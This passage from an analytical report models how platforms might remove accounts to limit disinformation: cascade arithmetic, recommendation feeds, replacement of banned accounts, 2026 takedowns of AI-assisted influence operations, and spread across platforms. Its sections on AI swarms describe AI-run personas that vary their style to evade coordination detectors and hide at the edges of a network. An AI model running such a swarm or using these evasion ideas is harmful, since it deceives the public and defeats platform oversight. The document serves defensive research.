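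How much this costs the campaign depends on how large it is compared with everything else in the feed. As an invented example, let R be 0.8 when the campaign is tiny, and let it fall in proportion as the campaign's posts dilute 10,000 others:

R = 0.8 × 10,000 / (10,000 + s)

With 100 introductions, R is 0.79 and the campaign gets about 480 sharers. With 10,000 introductions, R drops to 0.4, but the campaign still gets about 16,700. A hundredfold increase in posts therefore produces 35 times as much sharing, and accurate posts lose just as much of their own R. Versions of a single claim may reduce one another's spread more than this calculation assumes, because in the model from *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, earlier material on a topic also slows that topic's growth.

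Limited attention matters even more for choosing which accounts to target. Gleeson and colleagues found that a limited attention model fitted their Twitter cascades better than the independent cascade model did. In the limited attention model, a person's chance of resharing a given post is inversely proportional to the number of accounts they follow, so someone who follows 1,000 accounts is one-hundredth as likely to reshare it as someone who follows ten.

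An account's contribution to R is the product of how often items arrive, how likely the account is to share each one, and how many followers then receive it. If an account follows j others and has k followers, the independent cascade model makes its contribution proportional to j × k. With limited attention, the sharing probability is proportional to 1/j, so j cancels and the contribution is proportional to k alone.

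In the constructed network of ordinary accounts and hubs, removing the ten hubs in every thousand accounts lowers R by 97 per cent under the independent cascade model. If sharing probabilities are inversely proportional to the number of links, removing them lowers R by about 40 per cent. The reduction is only a quarter if the remaining accounts, with fewer posts to read, become more likely to share each one. Hubs are still the best accounts to remove, but each contributes as much to spread as dozens of ordinary accounts, rather than thousands as under the independent cascade model.

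Removing an account frees its followers' attention for other posts. Gleeson, Ward and O'Sullivan (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, studied the extreme case in which a screen holds one item and each new post replaces the last. If a moderator removes an account that reshares posts in that model, its followers' screens keep showing older items until somebody else's post replaces them. That post could be unrelated or another version of the same falsehood. An account's value as a target therefore depends on how many of the campaign's versions it passes on and what its followers would see instead, but a ranking based on the spread of a single post includes neither factor.

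### Versions that help one another

Items can also cooperate. Someone who has shared one story about a rigged election may be readier to share the next, even if the details differ. Suppose that version B has an R of 0.6 among people who haven't shared version A, and that people who have are three times as likely to share B. If A has already won over a fraction a of the people B reaches, then

R for B = 0.6 × (1 + 2a)

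B averages 2.5 sharers when a is zero and 3.6 when a is 10 per cent. Once a reaches a third, R is 1, and a version that would have died out alone can spread widely.

When related versions help each other spread, blocking one also reduces the others, so judging each version separately undervalues accounts that carry several. The best targets are accounts whose followers are likely to see several related versions, and these may not be the top spreaders of any single version.

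### When one exposure is not enough

In the models so far, a single exposure can make somebody share. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that people often want confirmation from several contacts before they adopt something risky or controversial, and called this complex contagion. People probably need only one exposure to share a funny picture, but may need more before they publicly accuse a neighbour's doctor of fraud.

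This overturns some of the earlier advice about whom to remove. In an ordinary epidemic model, removing an account that forms the only link between two communities is an excellent way to block spread. But if people share only after two of their contacts have, that account never shares anything, because it has just one contact on each side, so removing it achieves nothing. A complex contagion crosses between communities only over many links that run side by side, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, and a moderator would have to narrow the whole bridge to stop it.

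The number of accounts posting a claim also matters more when people need to see it from several accounts before sharing it. Suppose someone shares a claim after seeing it from two different accounts, and has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each account's post. If ten accounts post it, the chance of seeing at least two of the posts is 26 per cent. With five accounts it is 8 per cent, so removing half the accounts cuts the chance by more than two thirds. If one exposure were enough, the same removals would only reduce the chance from 65 to 41 per cent.

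A campaign benefits just as much from this arithmetic, since going from five accounts to ten more than triples the effect. An AI swarm could supply many versions of a claim from apparently unconnected people, which would look like independent confirmation. Each account may have so few followers and reshares that no ranking of individual accounts would put it near the top. A platform would have to look for groups of accounts that reach the same people with the same claim. Choosing the members of a group one at a time is also less reliable here, because the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection requires diminishing returns. With a fixed threshold of two, the first account adds nothing until there is a second.

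The best choice of accounts also depends on how people are assumed to respond. In the model by Zahoor and colleagues, people weigh support from friendly contacts against discouragement from hostile ones, respond only when the balance is strong enough, and can change their minds later. The best accounts to start from differed substantially from those that standard influence maximization and minimization would choose. These accounts were chosen to receive a protective message, not to be suspended, but the choice of accounts to suspend would presumably depend just as much on the model.

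### Broadcasts and chains

Two posts with 10,000 sharers each may have spread in very different ways. In a broadcast, nearly everyone reshares from one account, whereas person-to-person spread takes many rounds and no single account is responsible for much of it.

Goel and colleagues introduced structural virality to tell these apart. It is the average number of steps between pairs of sharers in the tree of who shared from whom. If 100 people reshare from one account, nearly every pair is two steps apart and the average is just under 2. If 101 people pass an item along a single chain, the average is 34.

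Most of the 219,855 cascades with at least 100 sharers had low structural virality, and bigger cascades were hardly more viral than smaller ones. For images and videos, the correlation between size and structural virality was essentially zero, and even cascades with 10,000 reposts or more had a median below 3. Popular petitions were the exception, with a median between 7 and 8. For news stories, the median rose with size, from about 3 for cascades of 100 to less than 8 for the largest.

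Deepfakes are images and videos, so if they spread like others do, most of a successful one's reach comes from a single large broadcast. Acting against the account behind that broadcast would then limit the spread far more than removing accounts that pass the fake on later. That account may not be the source. A celebrity who reposts a fake from somebody with 30 followers produces a cascade with nearly the same structural virality as a celebrity who made the fake, because the measure doesn't depend on who shared it first. Suspending the 30-follower account after the celebrity's repost would do little to limit the spread.

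These trees are partly guesswork. Goel and colleagues assigned each sharer to the followed account that had posted the item most recently, and estimated that this was the right account about 95 per cent of the time. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) found that the distribution of structural virality changed significantly under different assumptions about who had reshared from whom. Goel and colleagues' method would also count a person who finds a video in a feed, and follows nobody who posted it, as the start of a new cascade. Spread that a feed causes can therefore look like a rise in introductions.

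The shape of a cascade is a poor way to tell false posts from true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false news cascades on Twitter that had reached the same number of people and found their patterns indistinguishable. False news had larger cascades because people were more likely to share it, and larger cascades can be deeper and broader. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed from one another after matching. A study of whether AI-generated falsehoods spread differently from other falsehoods would also need to match cascades by size.

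In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander concluded from this that restraining hubs would be ineffective because it would slow true and false news equally. He compared it to closing concerts in a pandemic. He preferred measures that make people less inclined to share falsehoods, such as prompting them to think about accuracy.

Restraining hubs doesn't reduce true and false news equally if false news is more infectious. Suppose that false items have an R of 0.8 and true ones 0.5, and that restraining hubs lowers both by a quarter. The mean false cascade falls from 5 sharers to 2.5, while the mean true cascade falls only from 2 to 1.6. But true items are usually much more common. If there are a hundred of them for each false one, the platform loses 40 shares of true news to prevent 2.5 shares of false news. The objection therefore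 still applies to restraining accounts for being hubs, but much less to restraining them for repeatedly posting falsehoods.

### Views that don't follow the links

Recommendation feeds spread posts along routes that a map of followers leaves out. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that when someone opens X's For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. Models predict how the person would react to each post, and the system ranks the posts by those predictions.

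Let F be the views a post gets through followed accounts, and E the views the feed adds by showing it to other people. Suppose that the accounts a platform removes carried a fraction h of F. Then

remaining views = F × (1 − h) + E × (1 − c × h)

Here c measures how much the recommendations depended on those accounts. It is 0 if the feed would have recommended the post anyway, and 1 if recommendations fall in proportion to the lost sharing.

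Suppose a post gets 50,000 views from followers and 50,000 from recommendations, and the relays that carried 40 per cent of the follower views are removed. The post keeps 80,000 views if c is 0 and 60,000 if c is 1. If 90,000 of the 100,000 views came from recommendations, it keeps 96,000 or 60,000. So when a feed supplies most of the views, the effect of removing relays depends almost entirely on c. A hub's reshares may well affect what the feed recommends, since a burst of early reactions is the kind of signal that ranking models use. Measuring c would take an experiment in which a platform withheld a hub's reshares from some posts and compared their recommendations with those of similar posts.

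People who see a post through recommendations also reshare it, and cutting follower links does not reduce this part of R. If R is 0.8, with 0.3 coming from recommendations, cascades would still average about 1.4 sharers after every follower link was cut.

Audits give some idea of how large E is:

- **X.** *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports that about half the posts in a typical For You feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, up from 37 per cent in 2023.
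- **TikTok.** Most views come through the For You feed, from people who don't follow the creator, and follower counts are only a loose guide to reach, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), which relies on earlier audits for this.
- **Bluesky.** Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, classified 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 2023. In 62.3 per cent of cases the user already followed the author. In another 12.2 per cent a followed account had reposted or quoted the post beforehand. The remaining 25.5 per cent had neither connection.

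The Bluesky result is striking because the default feed simply shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Yet a quarter of interactions had no visible route along follow links, and reposts by followed accounts offered a route for only about an eighth. Most of the interactions without a visible route were still with nearby accounts, as 18.3 per cent of all interactions were with accounts two steps away in the follow network. However, Failla and colleagues counted reactions, and people may scroll past strangers' posts more often than they react to them.

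TikTok users seem only modestly more likely to engage with videos from accounts they follow than with other videos. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), users engaged with 38 to 41 per cent of the videos they saw from followed accounts and 34 or 35 per cent of the others. A view from a recommendation is evidently almost as valuable to a creator as a view from a follower.

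The share of posts from strangers is easy to overstate because, when a followed account retweets something, the data may list only the original author. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which studied Twitter before it became X, found that participants didn't follow about 4,800 of the roughly 12,200 accounts that appeared in the chronological feed. Those accounts appeared because followed accounts had retweeted them. An audit that looks only at authors would count these posts as E, although a relay delivered them and removing that relay would have stopped them.

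The code that X has published doesn't settle the matter. Bekavac and Mayer found that, by default, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. X can override both numbers in the live system. The published code also sets all 30 weights that combine the predicted reactions to zero, so outsiders can see which reactions the system predicts but not how each one affects a post's score.

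### Feeds that favour established accounts

Recommendation doesn't necessarily weaken the case for targeting. If a feed gives most of its extra views to a few established accounts, removing one of them takes away its recommended views along with its followers, and a new account posting the same thing won't start with either.

Wang and Singhal (2026) tested this in *Whose Posts Get Ranked* using Bluesky, where anyone can publish a custom feed with its own ranking rules. Different accounts often post exactly the same text, such as a news headline or a greeting. Wang and Singhal collected 64,853 sets of identical posts that were similar in age and were candidates for the same feed at the same moment. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't.

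The author's history with the feed explained part of the gap. When a newcomer, whose posts the feed had not shown before, competed with an author whose posts it had, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16 per cent of the time. Newcomers who had more followers than their rival still ranked lower in 74 per cent of cases. Wang and Singhal couldn't inspect how most of the feeds worked. Some may draw on a list of approved accounts, and the newcomer's disadvantage there would come from the list rather than a learned preference.

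X shows signs of the same tendency. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* found that its feed concentrated exposure on a few very popular accounts, for users of every political leaning. In 2023 X's code also multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still uses verification and a reputation score based on the follow network, with unknown weight.

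This makes it harder for a campaign to make up for removals with volume. If posts from new accounts get a quarter of the recommended views that posts from established accounts do, the campaign must introduce four times as many posts to replace the lost views. Being able to generate text easily doesn't help much with that, because the new accounts still lack history. A removal list for such a platform should rank accounts by the views the feed gives them as well as by their followers, since Wang and Singhal's result suggests that these two measures can diverge.

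TikTok looks less favourable to targeting. Most of the AI accounts that Stanusch and colleagues followed there were less than a year old, which shows that a new account can find an enormous audience within months. These accounts were successful specialists, so they don't show what happens to a typical newcomer. Where such rapid growth is common, removing an established account sets a campaign back much less.

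## What happens when the people behind a campaign respond to removals?

Two of the six assumptions are that, after a removal, the remaining accounts keep the same links and nobody takes the removed account's place. If these assumptions are wrong, the value of a removal depends partly on how long the campaign takes to replace the account and how long the removed account's followers take to find a similar one.

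### How long replacement takes

Suppose that an account lasts d days before the platform removes it, and that the campaign needs r days to replace it. The campaign then has a live account for this fraction of the time:

d / (d + r)

By this measure, speeding up removals achieves little. If d is 10 and r is 1, the fraction is 91 per cent. If the platform removes accounts five times as fast, after 2 days, the fraction is still 67 per cent.

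However, the formula treats a day-old account as equal to an established one. Suppose instead that every new account starts with no followers and gains 100 a day. An account removed after d days has an average of 50 × d followers while it is live. If its replacement appears r days later, the average audience, including the days with no live account, is 50 × d² / (d + r).

| Days until removal | Days to replace | Share of time live | Replacements per 30 days | Average followers |
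|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 0.3 | 4,950 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 2.7 | 455 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 1.5 | 250 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 10 | 67 |

When audiences take time to grow, removing accounts after 2 days instead of 10 cuts the average audience by 85 per cent, and the campaign has to supply almost four times as many accounts. Making replacement ten times slower cuts the audience by only 45 per cent, so finding accounts early reduces the audience more than making new ones hard to open. Early removal achieves less on a platform like TikTok, where most views come from people who don't follow the creator, so a new account's videos can spread before it has followers. It also achieves less if the campaign has spare accounts that already have followers.

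A campaign cannot replace a politician's million followers in a day, because they may have taken ten years to gather. The politician can open a second account, and supporters will search for it, but moderators can find it just as easily. A synthetic persona could return under a new name without being recognised, but it would lose its audience. Suspending prominent people is therefore likely to have the most lasting effect, but they were the people Twitter was least willing to suspend.

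The operators behind a campaign can continue after all of its accounts are removed. In October 2024, OpenAI described a covert Russian operation it called "Stop News", apparently run by a marketing company. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported another round of bans because the same operation was generating content again, this time aimed at Africa and the UK. The operators had also tried other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. If clients were paying for the work, the operators could have treated the loss of some accounts as a business expense.

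### Where the followers go

An audience can also form new links without any help from the campaign. In the constructed network of ordinary accounts and hubs, removing all the hubs (ten in every thousand accounts) cut R from 3.4 to 0.10 at T = 0.05. Those hubs had held 2,000 link ends. Suppose people then make the same number of new links, and the network is again random.

If the new links spread evenly over the ordinary accounts, each account has about six links and R is 0.25. If they gather on five new hubs with 400 links each, R is 6.8. This is twice what it was before the removals, because there are half as many hubs but each has four times as many routes through it.

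Real audiences won't regroup so neatly, but the example shows why a platform should watch which accounts gain followers after a large removal, and why a ranking made before the removal can mislead. After Twitter acted on vaccine misinformation, neighbouring sceptical communities grew. That growth is consistent with some regrouping, although the study did not trace individual followers.

### AI swarms: what exists and what is forecast

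Replacing accounts and writing for them used to take a lot of human labour. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that AI has made influence campaigns larger and faster to produce. AI could also run the accounts, which would be more serious.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper that *Science* published in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

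- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts repeated the same material on schedules that people set by hand. A swarm of AI-run accounts could detect that an argument was failing in one community and try a different one there, while each account kept a consistent persona.

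Some of the components exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed people's deep-seated beliefs, and the use of deepfakes in several countries' 2024 election campaigns. Researchers have also simulated groups of AI agents that coordinate and respond to feedback. The operators of one state-backed campaign published more articles when they adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

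In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The earlier paper's scenario, in which one operator directs thousands of personas that run millions of small experiments to find the best message, is still a forecast of what the technology might allow.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect campaigns to combine people and AI at first. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while AI would translate, vary the messages and help to maintain the personas. If they are right, the need for people will still limit how quickly campaigns can replace removed accounts for some time. A campaign can generate a persona in seconds, but it may have only two people who know the local arguments about, say, a particular town's water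 supply.

It's also unclear how much automation would improve the results. Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, to illustrate the limits of human labour. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. More staff or faster experiments might have helped, but if most of those users already agreed with the content, a swarm would have the same difficulty unless it reached other people.

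### Why rankings would miss a swarm

Most of the rankings favour accounts that are central to the network or widely reshared. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could instead work at the edges of a network, where political mobilisation often begins.

A hypothetical swarm of 1,000 accounts, each reshared 20 times in total, would have 20,000 reshares, and deleting any ten accounts would remove only 1 per cent of them. In the tweets that DeVerna and colleagues studied, deleting the top ten accounts removed about 35 per cent. No account in the swarm could have an h-index above 4, because an h-index of 5 requires at least 25 reshares. An ordinary user who had a few misleading posts reshared could rank higher.

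Platforms also look for coordinated accounts, usually by measuring how much two accounts' activity overlaps, for example in what they reshare or when they post. They flag overlaps that would be very unlikely if the accounts were independent. Accounts that copy one another are easy to catch this way. AI-run accounts with different styles and habits would overlap less, and might look like strangers who share an interest. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more of them, but it would also flag more fan clubs and protest movements.

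A swarm that hides in small accounts at the edge of a network reaches few people through each one, so it needs either a great many accounts or a popular account that relays the claim. A blocking method can find that popular account. The swarm's shared aim also leaves traces, since its accounts have to keep putting related claims in front of the same people. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for such patterns, with public audits. They expect attackers to adapt by imitating genuine grassroots movements, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover rather than to stop every one.

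### How much coordinated accounts have mattered

The concern about swarms assumes that coordinated accounts can get other people to share content. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how well earlier coordinated accounts on Twitter did this.

For the UK general election of 2019, they started with 49,331 reconstructed cascades. They analysed the 4,116 that had at least 15 sharers, included at least one coordinated account and were not too large to compute. For each one, they counted the ordinary accounts that had reshared directly from a coordinated account. They then worked out the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved from the best positions in that cascade:

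ρ = actual direct reshares / highest possible direct reshares

In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, ρ was often about 0.1. High values occurred mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts.

This is weak influence, but a ρ of 0.1 doesn't mean that coordinated accounts produced a tenth of the reshares. In a cascade of 1,000 accounts, for example, 900 might reshare directly from the original poster. The best placement would make the original poster one of the coordinated accounts, so the highest possible count is at least 900. Ten coordinated relays with five reshares each would have a count of 50, giving a ρ below 0.06. A low ρ can therefore simply mean that the most-reshared account was outside the coordinated group. The measure also leaves out any effect the relays had on what the feed recommended.

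The state-backed campaigns gave different results. Their coordinated accounts were ones that the platform had identified and removed. For each campaign, Di Marco and colleagues built a network of who had reposted whom, including ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags. They simulated independent cascades starting from all the campaign's accounts, with a sharing probability of 0.3 on every link, and compared their reach with that of cascades starting from the same number of accounts chosen by k-shell or at random.

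In most of the Iranian campaigns, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the campaign's accounts reached more people than the k-shell accounts. Campaigns from Russia, China and Thailand generally did less well. The number of coordinated accounts didn't explain the differences. Its correlation with relative reach was only 0.14 across the 16 networks with at least 500 accounts. The ranking of the three methods hardly changed at other sharing probabilities.

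These simulations measure how well placed the accounts were, and the test was lenient in two ways. Accounts in the highest shells tend to cluster together, so as a set they are not especially good starting points. The networks are also built from past reposts, so an often-reposted account has many outgoing links and automatically looks well placed. Di Marco and colleagues found similar results with artificial cascades, but they extracted these from the same networks, so the results are not independent confirmation.

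The coordinated activity in the UK may have been ineffective, or the detection method may have picked out the wrong accounts. It labelled UK accounts as coordinated only because they behaved similarly, so some may have belonged to enthusiastic party members. Either way, coordination is poor evidence that an account is influential. In a campaign like those from Iran, ranking accounts by past reshares might find many of the important ones. Removing the coordinated accounts from the UK cascades would probably have left most of the sharing intact.

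### Campaigns exposed in 2026

Companies exposed several AI-assisted campaigns in 2026, and the evidence about their reach varies greatly. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The first, from Iran, is useful because the same operation tried two methods. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. They also generated batches of social media comments. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, while the comments got few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though nobody knows how many of them saw the articles. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on its 1-to-6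 scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

The second campaign, from Russia, reached category 5, the highest level of any operation that OpenAI has disrupted. Its operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for. The operators said they also sent schools in Lima a fake official email asking them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

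Ranking social media accounts would have done little against either campaign's greatest successes, which depended on news outlets and a politician to spread the material. OpenAI likewise reports that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The sample includes only operations that used OpenAI's models and got caught, so it could be missing a skilful network of fake accounts. Front organisations do seem to be popular, though. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

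X's takedown that month was much larger. DiResta (2026) recounts in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, posted about American AI and energy policy. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* had described a similar effort, in which accounts probably based in China used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The size of the bot farm shows how much someone invested in it, but not how many people read the posts.

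DiResta, who used to analyse such takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." Before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter removed six networks that it had connected to China and Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) got no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. A platform could have removed most of that material with almost no effect on what people saw.

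Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven types of harm that include influence campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to produce articles. These cases show how propagandists use AI, but not how many people they reached. DiResta concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, though their effect on public opinion remains in question.

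Likes and reshares can also understate a campaign's effect. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, argue that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. They discuss a study that tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media to Google searches, which can show interest from readers who never reshared anything. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network of websites that seems designed for programs that collect AI training data rather than for human readers. Removing influential social media accounts would not directly affect that network.

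### Waiting to see where an item goes

The blocking methods described earlier select all removals before the cascade begins. An adaptive policy selects some of them later, based on who has already shared the item.

Suppose an item can leave a small group by two routes, each through one account that links to a separate community of 100 people. It has a 1/2 chance of getting through each route, and if it does, everyone in that community shares it. If the platform does nothing, an average of 100 people in the two communities share it. The platform can block one route.

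The average falls to 50 if the platform has to choose in advance, and to 25 if it waits to see which route the item takes, because the item then gets through only when it takes both routes at once. Waiting also avoids an unnecessary block in the quarter of cases where the item takes neither route.

But waiting helps only if the platform acts quickly afterward. If a third of a community has already shared the item by the time the block takes effect, waiting prevents 50 people on average from sharing it, the same as choosing in advance. With any longer delay, choosing in advance is better. Adaptive blocking therefore suits items that spread over days, and it may be useless for a video that peaks within an hour.

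An adaptive policy needs a live record of who has shared what, as well as the same map and sharing probabilities as the older methods. It also has to recognise reworded versions of a claim, or it will treat each one as a new item. Platforms have most of these data, but outside researchers usually don't. Tests have therefore mostly used simulated cascades on recorded networks, where the policy receives every share immediately and without error. The analysis by Di Marco and colleagues can't fill this gap because it works only after an item has finished spreading.

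### Planning for an opponent who is watching

An adaptive policy responds to the item, but it is still based on the assumption that the campaign doesn't respond to the policy. Game theory removes that assumption by modeling both sides as choosing their actions.

Suppose moderators can watch only one of two communities. A false post gets 100 sharers if it is posted in community A and 60 if it is posted in community B, but none in the community they are watching. If they always watch A because it is larger, a campaign that notices will post in B and get 60 sharers every time.

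The moderators can do better by choosing at random which community to watch. If they watch A with probability q, a post in A gets 100 × (1 − q) sharers on average and a post in B gets 60 × q. Both averages are 37.5 when q = 0.625, so the campaign can't average more than that in either community, even if it knows the probabilities.

If a platform always removes the accounts with the highest scores, a campaign that learns the rule can keep its accounts below the cut-off. Random checks of lower-scoring accounts make this tactic less reliable. The platform should randomise only which accounts its reviewers examine, because suspending people at random would be hard to defend.

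To calculate the best mixture, the platform has to know what the campaign's operators can do, observe and want. Their goals may be the hardest to determine. In the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. If they were rewarded for impressive reports, they might have been content with activity that reached nobody, and a model that assumes they maximise reach would predict their behaviour badly. Researchers have studied these games in theory and in simulation, but neither can show how well a model predicts the behaviour of real operators.

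### Removing the whole group

A platform can also treat a campaign as one target and remove all its accounts at once. Suppose a campaign has 50 accounts and can open five a week. If the platform removes five a week, the campaign stays at 50. If the platform removes all 50 in one day and then five a week as they appear, the campaign stays close to zero. The weekly number of removals is the same, although new accounts are harder to identify because they have done so little. If the platform misses some of the original 50, those accounts can follow the replacements and reshare their posts, which gives the replacements an audience from the start.

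To act on a whole group, a platform has to know which accounts belong together, but not which is most influential, so this approach could still work against a swarm in which no single account is important. DiResta explains that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns, device information and links between accounts that outsiders can't. Such signals could connect accounts that never post the same words, though they don't always reveal who is in charge. Outside researchers could see activity on several platforms, and for years companies gave them data from takedowns so that they could check the conclusions.

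A mistake does more harm because one wrong decision can remove many people. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other accounts. It will flag 800 campaign accounts and almost 5,000 genuine ones. A platform therefore needs further evidence before it suspends anyone.

People who are merely organised are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and some will be accused anyway. After residents of Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned data centre, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted that he had no evidence (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). Such accusations become easier to believe when real Chinese accounts are found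 posting on the same subject, even if hardly anyone read their posts.

When the evidence is suggestive but incomplete, a platform could use a milder measure than removal. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them or see fewer of them. A genuine user whose posts were labeled by mistake would lose some of their audience but keep their account. A swarm could attack the system by reporting its opponents' posts, so the platform would have to limit how much those reports affect the labels.

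Group removal is the only one of these three defences that platforms have used on a large scale, but the published results are mostly counts of the accounts removed. A better measure would be how much of the campaign's former audience still sees the same claims a month after the takedown, including from accounts created since.

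## What happens when a campaign runs on several platforms?

The one-platform assumption fails whenever somebody copies a TikTok video to Facebook or posts a screenshot of a tweet on Telegram. Even if a platform gets its own sharing ratio below 1, an item may keep circulating there, because some of its sharers lead people on other platforms to share it, and some of those people bring it back.

### Four sharing ratios instead of one

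In this invented example with two platforms, A and B, the sharing ratio becomes a table of four numbers. Each entry is the average number of new sharers that one sharer produces.

| | New sharers on A | New sharers on B |
|---|---|---|
| From each sharer on A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| From each sharer on B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If nothing crossed between the platforms, R would be 0.8 on each and the item would die out. With crossing, suppose 100 accounts on A share it and produce 80 new sharers on A and 30 on B. In the next generation, A gets 64 sharers from the 80 on A and another 9 from the 30 on B.

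| Generation | Sharers on A | Sharers on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| 2 | 73 | 48 | 121 |
| 3 | 73 | 60 | 133 |
| 4 | 76 | 70 | 146 |

The total grows by 10 per cent each generation, although the item would die out on either platform alone. Moderators on A would see sharing fall and level off, and might think they had dealt with the item just before sharing began to rise.

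After enough generations, the sharers divide between the platforms in a fixed proportion (half and half here), and each generation is then the same multiple of the one before. That multiple is the table's largest eigenvalue. It does the job that R does on one platform, so an item dies out if it is below 1. Repeating the multiplication until the growth rate settles is one way to find it, which Pei and colleagues describe as the power method. For two platforms there is also a formula. If a and b are the ratios within the platforms, and c and d are the ratios across them, then

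R = (a + b) / 2 + √( ((a − b) / 2)² + c × d )

In the example, this gives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Suppose A cuts its own ratio to 0.6. If A were the only platform, that would halve the mean cascade, from 5 sharers to 2.5. With B involved, R is still about 1.02, so the campaign still grows. A would have to get its ratio below 0.55 to stop the growth without B's help, but if both platforms cut theirs to 0.6, R falls to 0.9.

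A can also reduce what arrives from B by blocking links or recognising re-uploaded files. Reducing arrivals from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers R to 0.97, even if sharing within A stays at 0.8. Because the formula multiplies c by d, the second platform adds little to the spread of an item that crosses easily in only one direction. If B's own ratio is 1 or more, the item can keep spreading on B whatever A does.

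### Accounts that connect platforms

The 0.3 in the table is an average, and a few accounts may account for most of it. A bridge account belongs to a person or campaign that carries items from one platform to another. Suppose ten bridges carry everything that crosses between A and B, in equal amounts, and add almost nothing to sharing within either platform. If both platforms remove the same four, the crossing ratios fall to 0.18 and R drops to 0.98. Each of the four might have only a few hundred followers.

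Neither platform could identify bridge accounts from its own records. When the owner of a bridge account watches a video on platform A and uploads it to platform B, A records a viewer who didn't share the video, and B records a new post with no known source, which looks like an introduction. Ranking accounts on either platform by followers, past reshares or network position would miss the connection.

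Platform A also gains less by removing bridges alone. The owners of the removed bridges can often still watch A's videos and copy them to B, so A only stops videos from coming in. It would have to remove six of the ten bridges to get R below 1.

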